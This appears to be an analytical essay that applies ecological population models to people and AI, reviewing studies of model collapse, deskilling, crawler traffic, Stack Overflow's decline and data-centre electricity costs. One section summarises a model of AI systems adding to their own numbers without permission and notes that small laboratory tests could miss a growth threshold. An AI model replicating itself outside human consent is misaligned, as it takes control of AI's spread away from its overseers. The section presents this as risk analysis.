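Unlike a plant, which cannot leave its pollinators, people can stop using AI. But someone who cancels a subscription still pays the higher electricity price and still competes with AI for work. If people could leave freely and avoid every cost by leaving, they would do so once their income fell below 30, and the collapse would stop there.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) shows how people can also end up worse off while each of them uses AI by choice. Model collapse is the loss of quality when developers train AI models on the output of earlier ones. In the paper's model, people work in pairs. Each person can do their share by hand at cost c_h, with AI at a lower cost c_a, or not at all. Work done by hand is worth *b*, which the worker and their partner split equally. Work done with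 AI is worth *b* − *mx*, where *x* is the share of people who use AI and *m* is the strength of model collapse. People copy whichever choice has the higher payoff.

For tasks that people would do even without AI, the average payoff changes by

(c_h − c_a)*x* − *mx*²

compared with a world in which everyone works by hand. The expression has the same form as Hernandez's simplest coefficient, with the share of AI users in place of the partner's density. Baumann and colleagues plot an example with c_h = 2, c_a = 1.5, *m* = 2 and *b* = 4.5. The marginal effect of more AI use turns negative when 12.5 percent of people use it, and the net effect when 25 percent do. But people keep switching until half of them use it. The average payoff is 2.50 without AI, peaks at 2.53 and settles at 2.25.

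Too many people switch because each person who does saves the whole difference in cost but bears only a quarter of the harm. The rest falls on his partner, who shares in the poorer work, and on everyone else who uses AI, because the model gets slightly worse.

Baumann and colleagues prove that AI lowers the average payoff whenever some people still do such a task by hand once everyone's choices have settled. At that point AI users and manual workers must do equally well, or people would still be switching. Manual workers do worse than before AI existed, because some of their partners now contribute less than a person would, so AI users must do worse too. The argument holds even if AI work starts out better than human work, as long as its quality then falls far enough for some people to go back to working by hand.

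The result does not cover every task. When model collapse is weak, everyone uses AI, and the payoff in the same example with *m* = 0.4 rises from 2.5 to 2.6. AI also helps with tasks that people would otherwise leave undone, such as transcribing meetings. But in a version with two tasks, people who had grown used to AI for routine work also used it for work where it did harm, so a switch point found for one task may not hold when people do several.

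Of the published models of people and AI considered here, this one comes closest to a density-driven change from benefit to harm, but the harm comes from falling quality, not from anything AI consumes. Nobody has estimated *m* for a real task. Developers would reduce *m* by keeping AI-generated text out of their training data, which is why Baumann and colleagues recommend labelling and detecting such text.

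### Losing the ability to leave

People who leave the exchange fall back on what they can do without AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how that ability might fade. H is people's skill and D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

People learn at rate α by doing tasks themselves and forget at rate β as they delegate tasks to AI. They delegate more when AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and when others delegate. The small constant ε lets someone with no skill begin to learn.

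In simulations of 100 people, average skill settled at 0.59 when K was 0.85, at 0.16 when K was 0.90 and at 0.05 when K was 0.95. Park and colleagues place the threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply, but they describe this threshold as a hypothesis. The equations alone do not produce a threshold there, because a state with full skill and no delegation is stable for every K below 1. In the simulations, chance events push people out of that state even when K is below 1.

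This is a threshold in how capable AI is, and the equations don't include the number of AI systems. A rise in K is closer to a change in the partner's quality than to growth in its population.

Park and colleagues fitted parts of the model to data. In one of the four fields they used, endoscopists who had worked with AI for 12 weeks found 21 percent fewer precancerous growths without it, which gives a forgetting rate of about 2 percent per week. Fitting one rate to one decline cannot test the model. They also fitted three parameters to 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries, and the model explained 95 percent of the variation. But the scores date from 2003 to 2022, and internet adoption was used as a proxy for delegation, so the fit provides little evidence about AI.

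In a version with two skills, Park and colleagues found that using the time AI saves to learn something else helped people only while AI was good at one skill and not the other. They also describe the loss of skill as practically irreversible, although recovery in their tests took between 28 and 78 units of time, depending on ε. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI nearly doubled the skill they kept at K = 0.90, from 0.16 to 0.31.

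In the consumer–resource model, fading skill would lower r₁, people's own growth rate. With r₂ held at 0.30, a fall in r₁ from 0.30 to about 0.245 causes collapse, even without any growth in AI from other sources. Just before the collapse, people's income is about 42, while the income they could reach without AI has dropped from 30 to 24.5. AI therefore looks more beneficial if that income of 42 is compared with the 24.5 people could reach if AI disappeared today, rather than the 30 they could have reached if it had never arrived.

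### Growth without people's consent

Crawley and Tanaka study the part of r₂ that would come from AI systems adding to their own numbers without permission. If N systems work together, they write the growth of the population as

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

Here τ is the length of one attempt to add systems, p(N) is the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ is the number of systems added per existing system if it succeeds, and μ is the share of systems lost during the attempt. Cooperating systems succeed more often when there are more of them, so p rises with N. A small population then shrinks while a large one grows, even though no single system has become more capable. This is an Allee effect, like the one that makes suppliers decline when they are scarce.

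In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, 16 systems succeed 10 percent of the time but would need to succeed 20 percent of the time to make up for losses. The population starts to grow only above about 463 systems, so a laboratory that tested 16 would see no growth and might wrongly conclude that larger groups were safe. The threshold is very sensitive to how much the systems gain from cooperating, and doubling that parameter would lower it to about 86. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing populations gradually while measuring how their abilities change. They do not claim that any current population is near a threshold.

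Their equation suggests that it may be wrong to assume r₂ is constant. Growth without consent could be negative while there are few systems and become positive only because their number has risen for other reasons. But the equation has no variable for humans, so it cannot be used to determine whether the growth harms anyone. It also leaves out crowding, and Crawley and Tanaka note that scarce computers or better detection could slow growth in larger populations.

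### Governed mutualism and ecological indicators

Chakraborty's model is the most explicit attempt to treat people and AI as mutualists. Each person and each AI system has levels of physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, and AI systems also have a level of development. Links between people and AI are stronger when each side supplies what the other needs. The system moves in the direction that most increases a score, which rises with safety, mutual usefulness, reversibility and AI development and falls with conflict.

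The numbers of people and AI systems are fixed in the model, so it cannot show what happens as AI systems multiply. Chakraborty proves results about these links for a simplified version, in which a stronger link never lowers any of the levels. In that version, benefit therefore cannot turn into harm as it does in Holland and DeAngelis's equations.

The simulations use a smaller set of equations and allow worse outcomes. Of the 1,225 combinations of starting levels for AI development and governance, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to domination by AI and 7.0 percent to a state with little benefit. The starting level of AI development mattered most. An index of coexistence reached 0.99 with moderate governance, compared with 0.32 without governance and 0.35 with too much. Strengthening AI's side of the mutualism helped up to a point, after which domination increased. Chakraborty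 chose the parameters for illustration, so the percentages are shares of the starting points tested, not forecasts.

Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, use ecology differently, deriving three indicators for assessing the risk from AI from population and ecosystem models. They offer the indicators as a method to help with governance.

| Model | Human variable | AI variable | Does more AI turn benefit into harm? | Fitted to data? |
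|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Average payoff | Share of people who use AI | Yes, for some tasks | No |
| Park and colleagues | Skill | Capability, and share of tasks delegated | No, the threshold is in capability | Partly |
| Chakraborty | Viability, trust and legitimacy | Level of development | Not through numbers, which are fixed | No |
| Crawley and Tanaka | None | Number of active systems | No, the threshold is for AI's own growth | No |

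None of these models combines a human variable, a growing AI population and a harm that increases with that population, so their results cannot confirm the collapse in the one-way equations, but they are relevant to parts of it. Baumann and colleagues give a reason why people might use more AI than is good for them, Park and colleagues a reason why r₁ might fall, and Crawley and Tanaka a reason why r₂ might rise.

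### Is mutualism the likely outcome?

Some people expect powerful AI systems to live peacefully with humans even if their goals differ. Fighting a capable opponent takes a lot of resources, and cooperation or avoidance often takes fewer. People could probably wipe out bees, but they protect bees because bees pollinate crops. They mostly leave jellyfish alone. Greater capability would make conflict easier for an AI system, but also cooperation and avoidance.

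This is a reasonable argument against assuming that a powerful AI would attack. It is weaker against overexploitation, which can do harm without a fight, as when a fungus harms its plant by feeding on it. Species that live together today are the ones that survived, so counting peaceful pairs understates how often an encounter ended in extinction. Bees are also safe partly because replacing them would be costly. People's value to AI would fall if AI could get more of what it needs elsewhere, just as a partner's value falls in the model when r₂ rises.

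The model partly supports the optimistic view, since most starting densities in the running example lead to mutualism. Unlike a fungus, AI systems and their owners can also foresee a collapse. The consumer would lose more than half its own numbers in a collapse, so one that planned ahead would hold back. It is less certain that many competing owners would do so, because an owner who holds back bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with rivals, much as a cactus that aborts fruit also helps its neighbours.

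### Owners, prices and law

A more basic objection is that AI systems do not breed. Nearly all of them run because someone pays for the computers and can stop paying. On this view, owners, prices and laws determine how much AI there is, and a population model adds nothing.

*The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum post that predicts self-replicating AI systems by the end of 2027, gives some support to this objection. It estimates that running a frontier model takes a cluster of processors worth around a million dollars, and it acknowledges that people still control AI development. A commenter on the post expects artificial populations to compete with people for energy and computing power, but does not estimate when or how strongly.

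The objection changes what M₂'s equation means, but the equation may still be useful. AI capacity grows when owners expect it to earn more than it costs. Rising prices for electricity and chips slow that growth, as crowding does in the model. The term r₂ stands for revenue from anyone outside the population whose income M₁ measures. The threat can then arise without a rogue AI, as long as owners can keep expanding capacity profitably while most people spend less.

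The harder problem for the model is that people can partly choose its parameters. A legislature can tax data centres, limit their electricity use or give people a share of the profits, while a plant's options evolved over millions of years. Any prediction of collapse is therefore conditional on people leaving those parameters unchanged.

People may act too late if they wait for visible harm. In the earlier example, where r₂ jumps to 0.50, if legislators proposed a law only when income fell below 30, and the law took four units of time to pass, it would come after the collapse.

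How much this matters depends on r₂. If AI capacity shrinks whenever ordinary people and the businesses that serve them spend less, r₂ is close to zero, and people's income in the running example would settle at about 73, well away from collapse. If capacity keeps growing through a long fall in that spending, the owners' need for customers no longer protects people, and only law or the owners' restraint could.

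## Testing the model on what AI systems already take and give

Nobody can yet measure r₂ for AI as a whole, but in three exchanges people already count part of what AI systems take and part of what they give back.

| | Websites and crawlers | Public questions and answers | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Publishers and other site owners | People who write questions, answers and encyclopedia articles | Other customers of the grid |
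| What AI takes | Server capacity and copies of pages | Copies of text, and questions people would have asked in public | Power and room on the lines |
| What comes back | Visitors who follow links | Quick private answers | A share of the grid's fixed costs |
| Measure of density | Pages that crawlers fetch | Use of chatbots | Data-centre capacity |
| Whose welfare | Site owners, then readers | People with questions, now and later | Households |

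### Websites and crawlers

AI companies run crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, to collect training text and to look things up while answering a user. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, publishes a crawl-to-refer ratio for each AI company. This is the number of pages the company's crawlers fetch, divided by the number of pages people open by following links from its products.

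The ratios are high and unstable. In Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*, Anthropic's ratio fell from 286,000:1 in January 2025 to 38,000:1 that July. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) uses the same measure and shows the ratio for Perplexity, an AI search company, rising from 112:1 in January 2026 to 4,056:1 in October, while Anthropic's fell from 47,779:1 to 482:1. Growth in the number of AI systems cannot explain movements in opposite directions. A more likely cause is that the companies changed what they crawled and linked to, so the exchange rates themselves were changing.

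Some of the change in these ratios is measurement error. OpenAI's ratio more than doubled to 775 to 1, but SEOmator attributes most of that increase to a change in ChatGPT's links, which no longer show websites where a visitor came from. The ratio also depends on the purpose of the crawling. A crawler that only collects training text cannot send visitors back to a website, and according to PPC Land, training accounted for about 80 percent of AI crawling in the year to August 2025.

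The ratio also leaves out what each fetched page costs the website. The bandwidth use of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, grew by 50 percent after January 2024, and the foundation considers bots the main cause. In a text that The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reprinted, the foundation reports that bots generate 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. People mostly request popular pages, which nearby servers have already stored, while bots also request obscure ones, which the main data centres have to supply.

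These figures show that the cost grows with crawling, but not whether the growth is linear. They also do not include any benefit, so they cannot show the net effect changing from positive to negative.

Other sites receive something in return. According to Adobe figures cited by Digital Applied (2026), visits to US retailers from AI products rose by 393 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. A shop earns money when a visitor buys, even if a chatbot has already described the product to her. A newspaper that relies on advertising earns money when people read its pages, so the same crawler could help the shop and harm the newspaper.

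### What blocking and charging have done

A supplier that gives its partner less may also get less back. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, tested this with 30 large newspaper websites. A site can list unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt. About three quarters of these newspapers blocked crawlers this way, starting at different times from mid-2023. Zhao and Berman compared the change in their traffic after blocking with the change at newspapers that had not yet blocked or never did.

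Within six weeks, blocking reduced weekly visits by about 7 percent. A panel that records only human browsing gave a similar estimate, though it was too imprecise to exclude zero. The newspapers therefore seem to have lost readers as well as bots. Zhao and Berman think the main reason is that AI products mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them.

The loss may not last, since the estimates stayed negative but were no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Smaller sites, ranked 101 to 500, showed no loss. The main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google introduced AI summaries in its search results. Visits from search fell after that, and blocking may have a different effect now that more readers get their answers from a summary.

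Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) mentions reports of AI crawlers that did, and describes websites that refuse crawlers' requests outright. In mid-2025, Cloudflare announced a scheme that lets sites charge for each page a crawler fetches. No one, including Cloudflare, which sells such tools, appears to have published what websites earn from the scheme or whether crawlers fetch fewer pages when they have to pay.

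### One net effect, with and without readers

The newspaper results give a rough estimate of how many visits a newspaper gains each week by admitting crawlers instead of blocking them. The median newspaper in the data receives 3.59 million visits a day, or about 25 million a week, and seven percent of that is 1.8 million. The confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 3.3 million. Server costs would reduce the gain, but Zhao and Berman do not estimate them.

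Nobody seems to have published figures for what readers gain or lose, so the reader figures in the table are hypothetical. They are based on the assumption that AI products use the newspaper's articles in 10 million answers a week. The unit is the value of one visit to the publisher. Readers gain if an answer saves them time, and lose if it misleads them or keeps them from reading an article that would have helped them more.

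| Estimate of the publisher's gain | Publisher alone | If readers gain 0.1 per answer | If readers lose 0.1 per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +0.2 million | +1.2 million | −0.8 million |
| Central | +1.8 million | +2.8 million | +0.8 million |
| High | +3.3 million | +4.3 million | +2.3 million |

Readers would have to lose more than 0.18 per answer to make the total negative under the central estimate, but a loss of 0.02 would be enough under the low estimate.

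This is the net effect on one newspaper of admitting crawlers in a world that already has AI. Newspapers as a group might gain less, because some of the readers a blocked newspaper loses probably go to its rivals. Publishers may well be worse off than they would be without AI. If a summary replaces a visit, the publisher loses income but the reader saves time, so including the benefit to readers could turn a negative total positive. The total could turn negative again if the lost income led newspapers to report less.

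Because the study compares only two levels of access, it cannot show whether the benefit levels off as crawling increases.

### Fewer public questions

AI systems cannot use up what people have already written, but people may write less if they ask a chatbot instead of each other.

The clearest decline is on Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions in public. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compares it with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites, all of which ChatGPT was less likely to affect. After ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6 percent relative to the others. Later papers, including *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), cite a fall of 25 percent within six months.

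Easy questions disappeared fastest. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used an AI system to sort 54,600 questions by difficulty, 30 for each day over five years. Basic questions made up 33.5 percent before generative AI and about 6.7 percent three years later. Intermediate ones fell from 53 to 35 percent, so the share of advanced questions rose from about 13 to 58 percent. Despite this larger share, there are fewer advanced questions than before if the total has fallen by more than 77 percent.

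Other sites did not follow the same course. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares control groups with discussion groups whose questions a chatbot can answer. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions in the latter did not decline relative to the controls, and the results rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. One possible explanation is that many people on Reddit want other people's experience or company as well as an answer. However, Gao and Hahn had reported a fall of 8.3 percent for Reddit's advice communities.

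Wikipedia also shows little early damage. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) covers twelve languages and finds a significant fall in page views only in Swedish. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compares new articles that resemble what ChatGPT would write with articles that do not. Edits to the similar articles hardly changed, while edits to the dissimilar ones increased. If edits to the similar articles would otherwise have increased too, ChatGPT reduced the editing of those articles. But if editors simply moved to subjects that ChatGPT handles badly, the comparison exaggerates the loss to Wikipedia as a whole.

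All these studies compare periods before and after chatbots arrived, and most stop within a year or so. They can detect a fall in contributions, but they cannot locate a switch density because they do not compare different levels of chatbot use. They also do not measure people's welfare. A programmer who gets a good answer from a chatbot in seconds is probably better off, but people who would later have found that answer through a search engine may be worse off, because nobody posted it.

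### Do fewer contributions harm later models?

A shortage of new public answers could eventually hurt AI systems too, especially on questions about software that appeared after people stopped posting. The answers that are still posted may also be less varied. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow*, the people who stopped posting were mostly newer users with few ties to the site, while experienced contributors stayed.

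The same source gives a reason for doubt, citing work that found the remaining questions harder, longer and more informative than before. A model might learn more from a thousand difficult questions than from several thousand repetitions of easy ones. AI companies can also learn from conversations with their own users, although other developers and the public cannot see those conversations.

The results of these studies do not show that the decline of Stack Overflow slows AI's growth. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models on the smaller and the larger flow of questions and comparing them on new problems, which was not done in any of these studies.

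### How data centres can lower a household's bill

Electricity offers the best chance of finding a switch density, because new demand can both lower and raise what other customers pay. Power lines and plants have large fixed costs. Suppose existing customers use *Q* units of electricity and each unit carries a fixed cost of *f*. If data centres add a demand of *D*, pay the same charges and need no new lines, the same total cost is spread over *Q* + *D* units. Existing customers then save, on each unit,

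*fD*/(*Q* + *D*)

This is the benefit curve of the two-way equation, with existing demand as the half-saturation density and *f* as the ceiling.

Against this, grid operators have to run more expensive power plants, which raises the wholesale price for everyone. If that increase is *sD*, the net effect is a saving per unit of

*fD*/(*Q* + *D*) − *sD*

The marginal effect of data centres turns negative at *D* = √(*fQ*/*s*) − *Q*, and their net effect turns negative at *D* = *f*/*s* − *Q*. With the illustrative values *Q* = 100, *f* = 8 cents and *s* = 0.05 cents, the marginal effect turns negative when data centres' demand reaches about 26, and the net effect when it reaches 60. If scarce power pushes *s* to 0.08 cents or more, even the first data centre raises bills.

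New lines reduce the saving. If each unit of new demand requires *g* of additional fixed spending, the upper limit on the saving drops from *f* to *f* − *g*, so there is no saving if the new equipment costs more per unit than the old.

### What studies of past prices found

Simply comparing states could mislead, because companies may build data centres where they expect cheap power. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) deals with this by using the length of interstate highway that planners assigned to each US state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow the highways, and data centres follow the cables. Once population and economic output are accounted for, the 1947 plan should affect today's electricity prices only through data centres.

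Watten and colleagues found that data centres lowered household prices between 2015 and 2024. They describe the effect as 3.5 percent for each doubling of capacity, although their coefficient of −0.035 on a logarithmic scale implies about 2.4 percent. From 2019 to 2024 the effect was half as large. The benefit could be levelling off, but they suggest that the savings take years to appear, so a shorter period captures fewer of them.

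The method's weakness is that the highway plan never changes, so the analysis cannot compare each state with itself over time and has to rely on controls for how states differ. Two other studies had results in the same direction. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, found that real prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024, according to the American Public Power Association. For *The Load Factor Effect* (2026), the consulting firm E3 modelled the largest utility in Virginia with and without its data centres. E3 found that household rates would have been higher without the growth in data centres in 98 percent of more than 2,000 scenarios, and that customers saved about $2 a month in the middle case. CloudHQ, a data-centre company, paid for E3's work.

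Other researchers found small increases. Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* reports on a study of 385 data centres and 42 utilities by Rana, Kaps and Netessine. They estimate that data centres added $1.70 per megawatt-hour to household prices between 2020 and 2025, about 4 percent of the total rise. That is $1.70 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Ryu and Hiatt found that a doubling of a utility's data-centre capacity was associated with a 0.62 percent rise in household prices. The rise appeared mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, according to NCEA's *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief that Hiatt co-wrote. Faster-growing areas may attract data centres and have rising prices for other reasons, so this association could overstate the effect.

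The estimates disagree about the sign, but on either side the past effect on an average household was small.

The evidence of a rise is clearer for wholesale prices. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) simulated hourly electricity markets with and without data centres and found that data centres had raised US wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent. This is compatible with a fall in household prices, because the simulation holds the existing power plants fixed and leaves out the sharing of fixed costs. It therefore measures only the harmful term in the equation.

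### Has the sign changed?

When supply is tight, the cost rises faster than linearly with demand, because each additional unit brings a much more expensive plant into use. Kay and colleagues found that data centres had raised wholesale prices by more than 10 percent in the region that includes northern Virginia, which has the densest cluster of them. Texas, second in data-centre capacity, saw an increase of less than $1 per megawatt-hour, probably because it had built so much new generation. The switch density for data centres therefore depends on how quickly a region adds supply.

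Texas may still reach that point. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled 371 announced projects with a total capacity of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Roughly two thirds of that increase, about $11 per megawatt-hour, comes through wholesale prices. That figure is more than ten times the increase that Kay and colleagues found so far, which suggests that the effect is accelerating, but the two estimates come from different models and can't be treated as points on the same curve. If developers could build gas plants near the data centres, the household increase would fall to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour.

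The strongest signs that data centres have already begun to raise electricity bills come from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in and around the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available at times of peak demand. Its independent monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of four auctions to data centres, according to Tom's Guide's *AI data centers could be raising your electric bill*. In the first five months of 2026, PJM's wholesale costs were $16.25 billion higher than a year earlier. The monitor estimates that data centres caused $3.8 billion of that increase, according to Live in the Future. More than three quarters of it therefore had other causes, such as more expensive natural gas.

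So new demand, which once seems to have lowered bills, may now raise them where supply is short. Of the three exchanges, this comes closest to the pattern in the model. But the environment changed at the same time as density. Gas turbines are in short supply, tariffs have raised the price of solar panels, and transformer prices have risen 89 percent since 2019, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. Data centres cause some of the shortage themselves by competing for the same equipment, but nobody has measured how much.

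Bills could also rise if AI stops growing. Watten told Fortune (2026) that if utilities build for data centres that never arrive, they will have to spread the cost over fewer customers. Households would then be worse off because fewer partners arrived than utilities had built for.

### Who pays and who gains

Cornell University researchers estimated that data centres caused $8.25 billion of spending on four US grids in 2025, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*. The data centres paid only $3.12 billion of it, according to Kantra's *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs*.

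However, data centres cannot account for most of what households overpaid. In the same study, households caused just under $3.5 billion of spending and paid more than $16 billion, so they overpaid by at least $12.5 billion. Even if they had covered the data centres' entire shortfall of $5.13 billion, that would explain only about two fifths of the overpayment. The comparison covers only new infrastructure, so it leaves out what data centres contribute to the cost of the older grid.

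The benefits often go to people other than those who pay. Households in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio help to pay for lines that serve data centres in Virginia. West Virginia and Ohio had some of the largest cost increases and some of the lowest use of generative AI, according to CBS News. But counties that host data centres gain jobs and income. Yue and Zeng report in Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers* that employment rises by about 3.5 percent and wages by 5 percent when one opens. A worker in such a county may gain much more than they pay, while a poor household in the next state may pay without benefiting.

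### What a decisive series would record

Data that could settle the question would follow the same suppliers for years and measure their gains and losses separately. For electricity, the data would record how much power data centres draw each month in each utility's area and how much of that runs AI. Data-centre capacity is a poor substitute because data centres also run other services and many announced projects never open. The data would also split household bills into energy, power lines and payments for reserve capacity, show what data centres paid towards each, and include local incomes and use of AI.

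For websites, the same record would have to include the number of pages fetched, the cost of serving them, the number of visitors sent back, the site's income, and how much new material it publishes. For public questions, it would have to include how many people ask chatbots, how good the answers are, how many later readers would have used a public answer, and how well new models perform on subjects that people no longer discuss in public.

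Researchers can't set AI density the way they set the number of worms on a crayfish, but regulation could provide some of the variation a test needs. Some US towns have halted new data centres, and six states have set special terms for very large electricity users. If similar places adopt such rules at different times, researchers can compare them, as Zhao and Berman compared newspapers that blocked crawlers in different months.

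To test for a sudden collapse, the series would also have to continue while suppliers decline. It would show whether crawlers fetch fewer pages from a newspaper that has lost half its income, and whether data centres use less power when nearby households fall behind on their bills. It would also have to show how much of AI companies' revenue still depends on those suppliers.
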